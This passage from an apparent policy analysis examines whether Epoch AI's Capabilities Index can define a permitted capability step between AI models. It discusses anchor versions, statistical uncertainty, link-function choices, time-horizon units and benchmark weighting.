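These conversions are approximate because Epoch AI has added data since the paper, but they show how much the size of a step depends on the anchor. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is 12 points with the June version as an anchor and 15 with the October version. A law that set a permitted step in ECI points would have to name the exact versions of the anchor models.

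The published trends are consistent with either anchor. In the paper, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which converts to 13 or 16 points depending on the anchor. Epoch AI's more recent figure is about 14 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time. Ho and colleagues' equation for that relationship gives a doubling for every 4.5 or 5.5 points, again depending on the anchor.

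Ho and colleagues suggest counting in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since people may find the gap between two familiar models easier to grasp than points. One jump is 1.05 units, so the frontier rises by about half a jump a year, and o1-mini is about half a jump better than GPT-4. The researchers concede that intuitions about models are vague, and that it is hard to imagine which tasks a system two jumps beyond today's best could do.

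A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI value, a minimum meant to keep the values stable and fair. A value can still change after publication because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. A new result can alter a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. Globaia, which plots the index on its website, puts the shifts at a few points. At the recent pace of the frontier, three points are about two and a half months of progress.

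Shifts in index values are especially likely near the frontier. When a benchmark is new, few models do well on it, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, and their error bars for those difficulties are much wider. As stronger models are tested on the benchmark, the estimates of its difficulty and slope improve, and the index values of earlier models change as a result.

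This can happen even though two models are fixed at 130 and 150, because the distance between them in raw capability can change, which changes the size of a point. If new data widened that distance from 0.84 to 0.90 units, the step between any two other models would shrink by 7% in ECI points even if their capabilities stayed the same. Epoch AI has also said that it may change the anchors. A new model could therefore be within a permitted step at release and exceed it after the next update, or the reverse.

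### How well one number predicts the scores

If capability were a single quantity, a model's index value would be enough to predict its score on every benchmark, apart from chance. Ho and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the actual ones using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the benchmark's average score. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

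These results are good for such a simple formula, but the errors can still be large. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, predictions with an R² of 0.71 would typically be wrong by about 11 points. The comparison was also easy, because the formula had been fitted to the same scores it was predicting.

A harder check used METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. Ho and colleagues took a random 60% of the models for which METR had published a time horizon and fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of the horizon from capability. When they tested the line on the other 40%, the R² was 0.85. Using the science test GPQA Diamond in place of the index gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of the 18 did better than the index, but each of them shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and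 high correlations can easily arise by chance with so few.

Both checks span several years of rapid progress, and almost any measure of AI will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2023. A permitted step is between a model and its recent predecessor, which are much closer together, so these figures probably overstate how well the index measures single steps.

The formula's largest errors include predicting too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can recognize where a picture was taken, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images.

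Epoch AI's Greg Burnham had found the same pattern in nearly the same data using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that differ most between models. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation. The larger one corresponded roughly to their capability number. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", a profile with strong coding and weak vision and mathematics. An index with two numbers per model would fit the scores better, but a limit would then need a rule for combining the two numbers.

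Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low value on a single overall index despite being very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate versions of the index for domains such as software engineering and cybersecurity.

### What whole-benchmark averages lose

Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used only each model's average score on a benchmark. They did this because only average scores are published for many benchmarks, and they preferred to cover a wide range of tests. Earlier studies that applied the theory to individual AI benchmark questions covered far fewer benchmarks and a narrower range of difficulty.

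One drawback of using benchmark-level scores is that a test's influence depends on how its makers divide it into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues give the example of a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty. The questions and answers don't change, but the halves count as two benchmarks in the fit and together get about twice the weight. With question-level data, the split would make no difference.

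The plain least-squares fit also does not account for the number of questions in each benchmark. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a test with 50 questions. A prediction that is off by five points is clearly wrong on MMLU but could easily be off by chance on the small test, yet the fit gives both errors the same weight.

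An average also doesn't show which questions a model solved. Two models that score 50% might have solved the same half of a benchmark or opposite halves, and the index would be the same in both cases. Analysts need the results for each question to find faulty questions, as Hu and colleagues did, and to recompute scores without questions that have leaked into training data. A regulator could require developers to hand over these results, which Epoch AI has no power to do.

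### The change to a Bayesian model

Applying a step limit requires knowing how uncertain the difference between two models is, and the 2025 method handled this crudely. Ho and colleagues shifted one model's capability value away from its best estimate until a measure of error rose by 5%, and used the size of that shift as the error bar. They chose the 5% threshold themselves, and the resulting bar doesn't correspond to any stated probability that the true value lies inside it.

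Epoch AI replaced this procedure with a Bayesian model in 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparison between models.

A Bayesian model begins with a range of plausible values, called a prior, for each unknown capability, difficulty and slope. It also specifies how likely each possible score would be for any given set of those values. Combining both with the actual scores shows how probable each set of values is. The penalty in the older fit worked much like a prior because it favored moderate values, but the least-squares calculation returned only one best answer.

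To compare two models, analysts can draw thousands of complete sets of values and measure the gap between the models in each one. If a new model is more than five points above its baseline in 900 of 1,000 sets, the probability that the step exceeds five points is 90%. Separate error bars for the two models don't give this probability, because the models' errors are correlated. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a test used to estimate both capabilities, both estimates are too high by a similar amount, and the gap between them hardly changes. Two models can therefore have overlapping error bars even when one is almost certainly more capable.

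The uncertainty in a model's index score is large compared with the steps a limit might allow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval is almost seven points wide, which equals about half a year of progress at the frontier. It extends further above the estimate than below it, probably because a strong model scores near the top of many tests, where a large difference in capability changes the test score only slightly.

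Tim H (2026), in the November forum post *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes the revised index for depending on how perfect scores are clipped, that is, replaced with slightly lower ones. Statistical models that use log-odds often clip scores because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The replacement value can matter a great deal, since 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9. Least squares on the scores themselves is much less sensitive to this choice, because the two scores differ by less than one percentage point. The strongest AI models are the most likely to have perfect scores, and a step limit would mainly concern those models.

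### Other ways to build an index

The simplest composite index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Its designers choose the benchmarks and decide how much each one counts. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is one example. Anyone can check such an average with a calculator, and one model's value never depends on how other models did. These are considerable advantages over the ECI for setting a legal limit.

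A weighted average does not account for difficulty. If two tests have equal weight, a rise from 50% to 60% on one adds as much to the average as a rise from 90% to 100% on the other. The average can also saturate like any single benchmark, and every model has to take every test. When the tests change, someone must rerun the old models, or their scores can't be compared with the new ones. Globaia used the Artificial Analysis index for its chart of AI progress until November 2026. Version 5 of the index had re-scored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023, and Globaia switched to the ECI.

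Leaderboards such as LMArena use human votes instead of benchmarks. People see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site calculates ratings similar to chess Elo ratings. The mathematics closely resembles the Rasch model, except that each AI model faces another AI model instead of a question, so the log-odds of winning depend on the difference between their ratings. The method needs a constant supply of votes and doesn't estimate how difficult any benchmark is. It also measures what voters like, which may have little to do with danger. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

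An index can also use difficulty ratings made in advance. Raters might judge how much knowledge, reasoning or sustained attention each task demands, and a model's level on each scale would be the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A new task could be added as soon as it was rated, before any model had tried it. The result would be a profile of several numbers, each with a meaning that people can describe in words.

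METR's time horizon applies this idea with a single demand, the time a task takes a human. This unit is easy to understand, but the method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The paper combines item response theory with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data, to convert human time into difficulty for AI.

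The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were therefore hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Advancing from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The revised horizons also better predicted results held back from the fit (cross-validation). A rating that makes sense for people can therefore be a poor measure of difficulty for AI, and only AI results can show where it is wrong.

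METR now uses a measure called MCI, which has its own modeling method, in addition to the time horizon. MCI appears in METR's capability update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update covers public models and the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research, a much narrower target than the general capability that the ECI is meant to capture.

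## Whether equal index gains are equal steps in capability

A limit of ten ECI points per model would treat a rise from 100 to 110 and a rise from 140 to 150 as the same step. Epoch AI says the two gains should in theory be equally impressive, because the scale is linear. But it warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. For example, when the index was launched, the length of the software tasks that models could complete roughly doubled with every five points.

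Critics of the index doubt that equal gains are equal steps in capability. They argue that the equal intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, and that no one can check those assumptions from benchmark scores. If they are right, a points limit could be much stricter at one level than at another without anyone being able to tell.

### What an interval scale requires

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies his classification to tests of AI. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, the numbers give only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say one thing is twice as long as another.

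Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps equal differences equal, since 10, 20 and 30°C become 50, 68 and 86°F. Squaring the Celsius numbers gives 100, 400 and 900, which are no longer evenly spaced. The squared numbers rank these temperatures just as well, but setting a permitted step between models requires a reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

The ECI's anchor values of 130 and 150 are arbitrary, but this is harmless because changing them shifts or stretches the whole scale evenly. The problem is the curve that converts scores into capability. *Artificiality's First Exam* notes that the choice of scale is arbitrary for a latent factor, a quantity that analysts infer from test results and never observe.

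### The argument against equal intervals

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody observes a model's capability. The index's data are benchmark scores.
2. A difference between scores becomes a distance in capability only through a link function. The ECI uses the logistic curve, largely by convention.
3. Other curves fit benchmark scores about as well.
4. Those curves put models in nearly the same order but space them differently.
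5. The ECI formula also gives every benchmark the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching it. Without that assumption, the scores would be compatible with any spacing that kept the order.

They conclude that the spacing between models comes from the analyst's choice of curve, and that the scores alone could not have produced it.

Suppose four models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark with a slope of 1. Under the logistic curve, each step between them is one unit of capability. The complementary log-log curve, score = 1 − exp(−exp(x)), is a common alternative in statistics. *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) describes it as approaching 1 more quickly than it approaches 0. Under this curve, the same three steps are about 0.64, 0.48 and 0.36 units, so the last is little more than half the size of the first.

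Because the unit is arbitrary, only the relative sizes of the steps matter. The following table sets the first step to 1 for six curves:

| Curve | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probit (from the normal distribution) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Log-log (its mirror image) | 1 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Cauchit (from the Cauchy distribution) | 1 | 1.87 | 4.64 |
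| Straight line | 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

If a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is worth ten index points and the permitted step is eight, then a rise from 88% to 95% exceeds the limit under the logistic curve, where it is worth ten points, but not under the complementary log-log curve, where it is worth 5.6.

The example exaggerates the problem for a composite index. A model that scores 95% on one benchmark will score closer to 50% on a harder one, and the curves differ less around 50%. Under the complementary log-log curve, the step from 50% to 70% is 83% as large as the step from 30% to 50%, while under the logistic curve the two steps are equal. If benchmarks of every difficulty were available and all followed the same curve, fitting the wrong curve would cause small errors that repeat along the scale but don't accumulate. A ten-point gain at 110 would then be roughly comparable to a ten-point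 gain at 170, although comparisons of two- or three-point gains could still be somewhat off.

The comparison between 110 and 170 therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, the shared curve. If every capability C is replaced with e^C and each benchmark's curve is redrawn to match, the predicted scores stay exactly the same. But the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, which were equal, become 4.7 and 12.7 units. Only the premise that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape excludes this alternative scale.

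That rule is doubtful even if every task follows the logistic curve, because the mix of tasks within a benchmark changes the shape of its curve as well as its slope. For example, a benchmark could have half its tasks at a difficulty of 0 and half at a difficulty of 6, all with a slope of 1. As a model's capability rises from 2 to 4, its score rises only from 45% to 55%, because it has nearly mastered the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones. A logistic curve with a shallow slope can match the scores in that range, but it predicts 77% for a model with a capability of 9, whose actual score would be 98%.

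Epoch AI has departed from the shared curve where it had the data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) builds a separate index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It first rescales each score between the level a model would reach by guessing and the highest level possible on that question. This corrects for floors and ceilings, but the curve between them could still vary between benchmarks.

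### Other curves on real data

The best available test of the third premise is in an appendix to the 2025 paper on the ECI method. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and compared the two with ten-fold cross-validation. The results were nearly identical, with an R² of 0.868 for the straight line and 0.864 for the logistic curve, and a typical error of about ten percentage points for both. One standard criterion for comparing statistical models slightly favored the logistic curve.

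This supports the critics. On one benchmark, the step from 88% to 95% is three times as large under one curve as under the other, yet the two curves fit the data almost equally well. But the comparison measures how well each curve predicts scores, and doesn't show how much the choice of curve would change the gaps between actual models. Apparently nobody has published the sizes of recent steps on the ECI under several curves, which would be the most useful test for anyone drafting a limit.

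METR's data on software tasks have received more attention of this kind. METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Toby Ord found a simpler rule that also fit the data well. Under that rule, an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Plotted against the logarithm of time, the success rate follows the log-log curve in the table. Later analyses used Weibull curves, which allow the risk of failure to change during a task, and found that the risk seems to fall, after which Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk.

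*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that even this falling risk could be an illusion. If some tasks are riskier than others throughout, the longest tasks that agents complete will tend to be the less risky ones, so the average risk will appear to fall even though it is constant within each task. The mix of tasks can therefore produce the shape of the curve fitted to them, as in the imaginary benchmark above.

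### Strict assumptions or only an order

The Rasch model can give the intervals a definite meaning. All its questions have the same slope, so a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of one unit in capability multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 148 on one with a slope of 5.

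A Rasch version of the ECI would need many benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and would probably have to leave out most of the existing ones. Its unit would also measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 1% to 3% both triple the odds. If the questions are open research problems, the second rise could be more alarming, because a model has begun to solve problems nobody had solved before.

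Mokken scaling, a method from 1971, assumes much less. It requires only that the chance of success on each question never falls as capability rises, and it doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve relating the two. A stricter version also requires the questions to have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. Because these assumptions are weak, the method can rank test-takers but can't measure the distances between them.

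Even ranking AI models by capability can be hard. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives an example in which one system solves about 40% of the easier FrontierMath problems and 20% of Tier 4, while another solves 60% and 5%, so neither is plainly better at mathematics.

The ECI's assumptions fall between those of the two methods. They are still open to the critics' objection, but they aren't strong enough to make a point equal a fixed change in the odds of success. A regulator who accepted only the ordering that Mokken scaling provides could still enforce a ceiling or a lag, but not a permitted step.

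A reader of the Y-axis post suggested a different unit. Each benchmark would count as a contest between every pair of models, and their Elo ratings would give the chance that one outscores the other. This unit has a clear meaning, but it ignores the margin of each win. A new model that is one percentage point better on every benchmark would win every contest, just like a model that is 40 points better.

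Under some theories of capability, the question hardly arises. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, compare several theories from the study of human test-takers. Classical test theory defines capability as the average score, so a gain of five percentage points is the same step everywhere. Cognitive diagnostic models describe capability as a list of skills that a test-taker has or lacks, so a step would be a set of newly acquired skills, with no natural size. In experiments on how models respond to reworded questions, Jo and Wilson found that reported performance could depend strongly on the theory chosen. They don't call any theory correct, but ask evaluators to state which one they are using.

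### Precedents in human testing

Psychologists have argued about these questions for decades. Joel Michell challenged the field to show that traits such as intelligence are quantities at all. He argued that psychometricians had built equal intervals into their models as an assumption, when they needed evidence for them. Makers of traditional IQ tests, for example, rank people by their raw scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are therefore equal by definition.

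Michell also pointed out that the Rasch model gets its intervals from the randomness in people's answers. A test-taker who never slipped or guessed would solve every question up to some level of difficulty and none above it, and such results would show only an order. AI models may be closer to this than a simple Rasch model implies. In their analysis of time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran the same AI on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and had the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts.

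The ECI's closest counterpart in human testing is vertical scaling, which puts exams for different school grades on one scale to measure how much children learn from year to year. Hardly any child takes both the third-grade and the eighth-grade exam, so testers link them through questions or pupils shared by neighboring grades, much as the ECI links two benchmarks through the models tested on both.

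Depending on the method, the same children can appear to learn faster every year or to slow down. The table of link functions shows how. Suppose the average score on a shared set of questions is 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in four successive grades. Under the logistic curve, the children progress steadily. Under the complementary log-log curve, their last yearly gain is 44% smaller than their first, and under the log-log curve it is 21% larger.

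School testers also have much better data than Epoch AI. They can try hundreds of questions on thousands of pupils, while the ECI uses a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models, and most of the models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. If testers have not been able to establish how fast children learn by using vertical scaling, the ECI is unlikely to show how the step from 110 to 120 compares with the step from 170 to 180.

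### Past jumps as a unit

A scale can be useful without a perfect theory if people know what its numbers mean in practice. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it called the index an abstract number, with no human baseline and no value that corresponds to artificial general intelligence. Its website now converts an index value into expected scores on individual benchmarks, which helps readers imagine what a model can do. But the conversion uses a logistic curve for each benchmark, so it isn't independent evidence that the index has equal intervals.

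Past jumps between well-known models, such as the "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" that Ho and colleagues suggested, are easier to relate to experience. The following steps come from one list of index values published by Epoch AI:

| Earlier model | Later model | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (99.9) | LLaMA-65B (109.7) | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 (113.0) | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | 13.2 |
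| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | GPT-5.1 (149.6) | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 12.5 |

The first and fourth rows are close to Epoch AI's example of steps from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Meta released LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-65B on the same day, and the larger model had five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-5.1 came out about ten months after DeepSeek-R1. The two steps could still be equal, since equal steps can take different amounts of time and money. Few people have used all four models enough to say whether the steps feel the same.

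Many users were more impressed by the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But in an extended analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues found an index gain of about 0.6 units for the first jump and about 1.0 for the second. One explanation they offer is that users saw many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so progress seemed more gradual. Another is that the estimates for early models rest on little data. The index may also stretch the upper part of the scale or compress the lower part, and the scores can't rule this out.

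The reference models also need to be identified by exact version. Epoch AI gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a value of 121.9, more than four points below the March version. With the June version, the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 is 9.0 points instead of 13.2, and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 28.1 instead of 23.8. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone is more than 12 points wide.

A limit defined by a past jump is a limit in points. "Half a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" means about 12 points, and applying it at an index score of 170 assumes, as any other points limit does, that equal gains in points are equal steps in capability.

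### Task length as a unit

METR's time horizon may be a more concrete unit, because a legislator can understand a difference in minutes or hours without knowing any statistics. Ho and colleagues could predict the horizon from a model's capability (C) with an R² of 0.85. Their equation, horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

But under the same equation, whether equal index gains are equal steps depends on whether the steps are measured as ratios or in hours. Suppose that 150 points correspond to a horizon of 3 hours and that every five points double the horizon. A rise from 110 to 120 then takes a model from tasks of about 42 seconds to tasks of about 3 minutes. A rise from 170 to 180 takes it from 48 hours to more than 190, or nearly five working weeks. Both are fourfold increases, but the second is thousands of times larger in hours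 of work that a person could hand over.

Measuring capability in hours also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.6 is five points above Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's list, and in one version of METR's data their time horizons are 719 and 293 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would have been a larger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a simple model to show how the same progress can look slow or explosive depending on the metric. If a task consists of n independent steps and the chance of an error at each step is ε, an AI has an even chance of finishing the task when n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε). Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the score on single steps by half a percentage point but doubles the length of task the AI has an even chance of finishing, from 69 steps to 138. Which of these gains should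 count as the size of the step between models depends on whether the danger comes from single actions or from long chains of them.

If the limit counted doublings of the time horizon, each doubling would have to be an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis contradicts this, because it found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. They also compared an AI with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon. The two had similar chances of success at every task length, so the jump between them was small, though it looks large on METR's chart.

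Nguyen and Fithian also found that the AIs' underlying Rasch abilities, rescaled to minutes, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's figures may therefore be a sound measure of ability on these tasks even where the label in minutes is misleading. But the match depends on the nearly linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time over most of the present range of tasks, which ends at about 30 hours. Longer tasks could be unusually easy or hard for their length, and on the mapping above, a model at 170 is already beyond that range.

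Outside software, the time a task takes a person also tracks its difficulty for AI agents less closely. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, 44% of the tasks that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour were hard for agents, compared with 76% of those that take more than two hours. Many of the short tasks are hard because of what agents have to see and click. A horizon limit based on software tasks would be a poor measure of steps in such skills.

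### What a points limit can rest on

Defenders of the index can reply that the order of models hardly depends on the curve, and the critics agree. They point out that replacing each model's ECI value with its rank would barely change the familiar charts, since the two correlate at about 0.97. A stable order is enough to support a ceiling or a lag, but not a points limit, because ranks are a bad measure of distance. A developer who released ten small upgrades could move up ten places, while one who released a single model with the same total gain would move up one.

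Broad trends are also fairly robust. An Epoch AI study found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as others. However, the measures are less independent than they look. Two use logistic item response models, and Epoch AI first took the logarithm of the time horizon to make its scale roughly linear. Several growth curves also fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. This evidence can show that progress sped up in 2024, but applying a limit requires distinguishing a step of four points from one of six.

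The trend can also be used to convert points into time. At 14 points a year, one point is about 26 days of progress at the frontier, and a limit of five points would allow about four months of progress. But Epoch AI puts the pace for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, and at that pace five points would take ten months. The conversion therefore applies only to the period in which the trend was measured.

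The most useful reply is that a legal limit can rest on a convention. Noise laws set limits in decibels, a logarithmic unit, and they work even though nobody thinks each additional decibel does equal harm. Inspectors with calibrated meters get the same reading, and lawmakers choose the limit based on how noise affects people. If a law fixed the curve and the other choices behind an index, two auditors could likewise agree on whether a model had exceeded its permitted step.

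Such a convention makes a points limit enforceable, but it can't ensure that a five-point step is as safe at 170 as it was at 110. A regulator doesn't need that guarantee if it can change the limit. The relevant comparison is with recent steps near the frontier whose consequences people have seen, such as the 3.3 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Close to those models, much the same benchmarks distinguish old models from new ones, and the choice of curve can't distort the comparison as much. The regulator would have to repeat the comparison as models improved, since a limit chosen at 150 gives little assurance at 175.

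## Which benchmarks go into the index

Even with an agreed curve, the size of a step depends on which benchmarks the index includes. A model that has improved mainly at coding takes a large step on an index of coding tests and a small one on an index of vision tests.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself must also be easy to run. None of these criteria concerns danger. Two of them could affect the size of a measured step, because developers are most likely to train for widely used tests, and unsaturated tests have the most room for gains.

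The collection changes quickly. The 2025 paper used 38 benchmarks, while Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with index values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, nearly all of them older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Five benchmarks from the 2025 paper are no longer listed, including VideoMME, a test of understanding video. METR's time horizon, which Ho and colleagues used as an outside check on their method, is now one of the inputs, so its agreement with the index is weaker evidence for the current version than for the original.

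The long-run trend doesn't depend heavily on any particular test. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times, each time without a random subset of the benchmarks. The frontier usually rose between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. If the rise estimated from the full set equals 14 ECI points a year, that range is about 11 to 16 points. A single step between models depends on far fewer scores than the trend, so it probably varies more with the choice of benchmarks.

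### How a benchmark gets its weight

Because the fit sets the weights, a benchmark's influence on a model's index value depends on the benchmark's slope and on how close the model is to solving half of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, which has the same difficulty (145.4) but a different slope.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
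|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Around the middle of the scale, a gain of ten percentage points corresponds to about five ECI points on WeirdML and about two on ARC-AGI. If scores on both tests typically miss the prediction by ten percentage points, an ARC-AGI score locates a model to within about two ECI points and a WeirdML score to within about five. Statistical fits weight evidence by the inverse square of its error, so ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML.

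For a model at 165 on the index, WeirdML would count about twelve times as much as ARC-AGI if scores on both had the same error. The model's expected score is 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML. Epoch AI's current method assumes that scores near 0% and 100% are less noisy than those in the middle, so a nearly saturated test like ARC-AGI keeps more influence than it does in this calculation.

The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* does a similar calculation for FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% puts a model at 161.6 ECI points, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The post warns against relying on the exact figures, but an error of four points would make a five-point limit very hard to enforce with that benchmark alone.

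Test makers influence these weights, usually without meaning to, because the spread of difficulty among their questions determines the slope.

The current method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it gives more weight to benchmarks whose scores are close to what the others predict. A benchmark that accurately measures an unusual skill can therefore get little weight, because its scores don't follow the general pattern.

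The number of benchmarks for each skill also matters, since splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight. Suppose a new model is eight points above its baseline according to a coding test and two points above it according to an equally informative vision test. The index would show a step of about five points. For the same model, the step would grow to six if the makers of the coding test published it as two benchmarks, and it would be more than seven if the coding test were as steep as ARC-AGI and the vision test as shallow as WeirdML.

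Epoch AI's list has separate entries for two versions of ARC-AGI, two versions of OSWorld (a test of computer use), and the easier and harder tiers of FrontierMath. The newer version or higher tier is harder, so including it extends the range of the index, but it also gives each family more influence than a single benchmark would have.

The current method includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A very strong model could score above 90% on so many tests that it would have no ECI value until someone wrote harder ones.

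### More than one kind of ability

Skills improve together to a considerable extent, which makes the choice of tests matter less. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that sparse data over a long period inflates the correlations between benchmark scores, so the links between skills are probably weaker among models released only months apart.

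Greg Burnham reports in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the largest principal component accounted for about half of the variation between models. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, so models that scored high on it tended to do well across the benchmarks.

The next component, "Claudiness", was barely larger than expected from random data. It gave positive weight to tests of models as agents, such as operating a computer or doing tasks in a simulated company, and negative weight to FrontierMath Tier 4 and tests of video understanding and visual physics. Claude models, which Anthropic had developed with a focus on coding agents, scored highest.

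Claudiness also affects the unit of the index. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the five models with the most Claudiness, and GPT-5 was among the five with the least. Adding more agent tests would probably narrow the measured difference in capability between them, but the index would still set it at 20 points. Each point would then stand for less capability, so steps between other models would be larger in points. Adding vision tests would do the opposite.

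Burnham considers two reasons why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may govern performance on all these tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve each of them because customers want them all. Burnham sees Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities. If they are separate, a developer under an index limit could keep its average gain small by neglecting some skills while making rapid progress in others.

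*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six explanations for how more than 4,000 openly available models answered individual questions from six benchmarks. It prefers a structure with one general ability and a separate, smaller ability for each benchmark. When used to predict held-back answers, this structure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time. A structure with only a general ability did so 90% of the time, so one number captured most of the pattern but not all of it.

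General ability rose reliably with model size, but several separate abilities hardly changed. Some training practices moved separate abilities in opposite directions. For example, models tuned to follow instructions did better than their general ability predicted on a test of following instructions, and worse on a test of informal reasoning. An average of the two tests could stay the same even when what the model can do changes a lot.

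Hardy and colleagues also found that the top of the ranking was the least stable part. When they ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of leaderboard score, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Most of the models were variants of a small number of base models, so the result may not hold for the few large models at the frontier.

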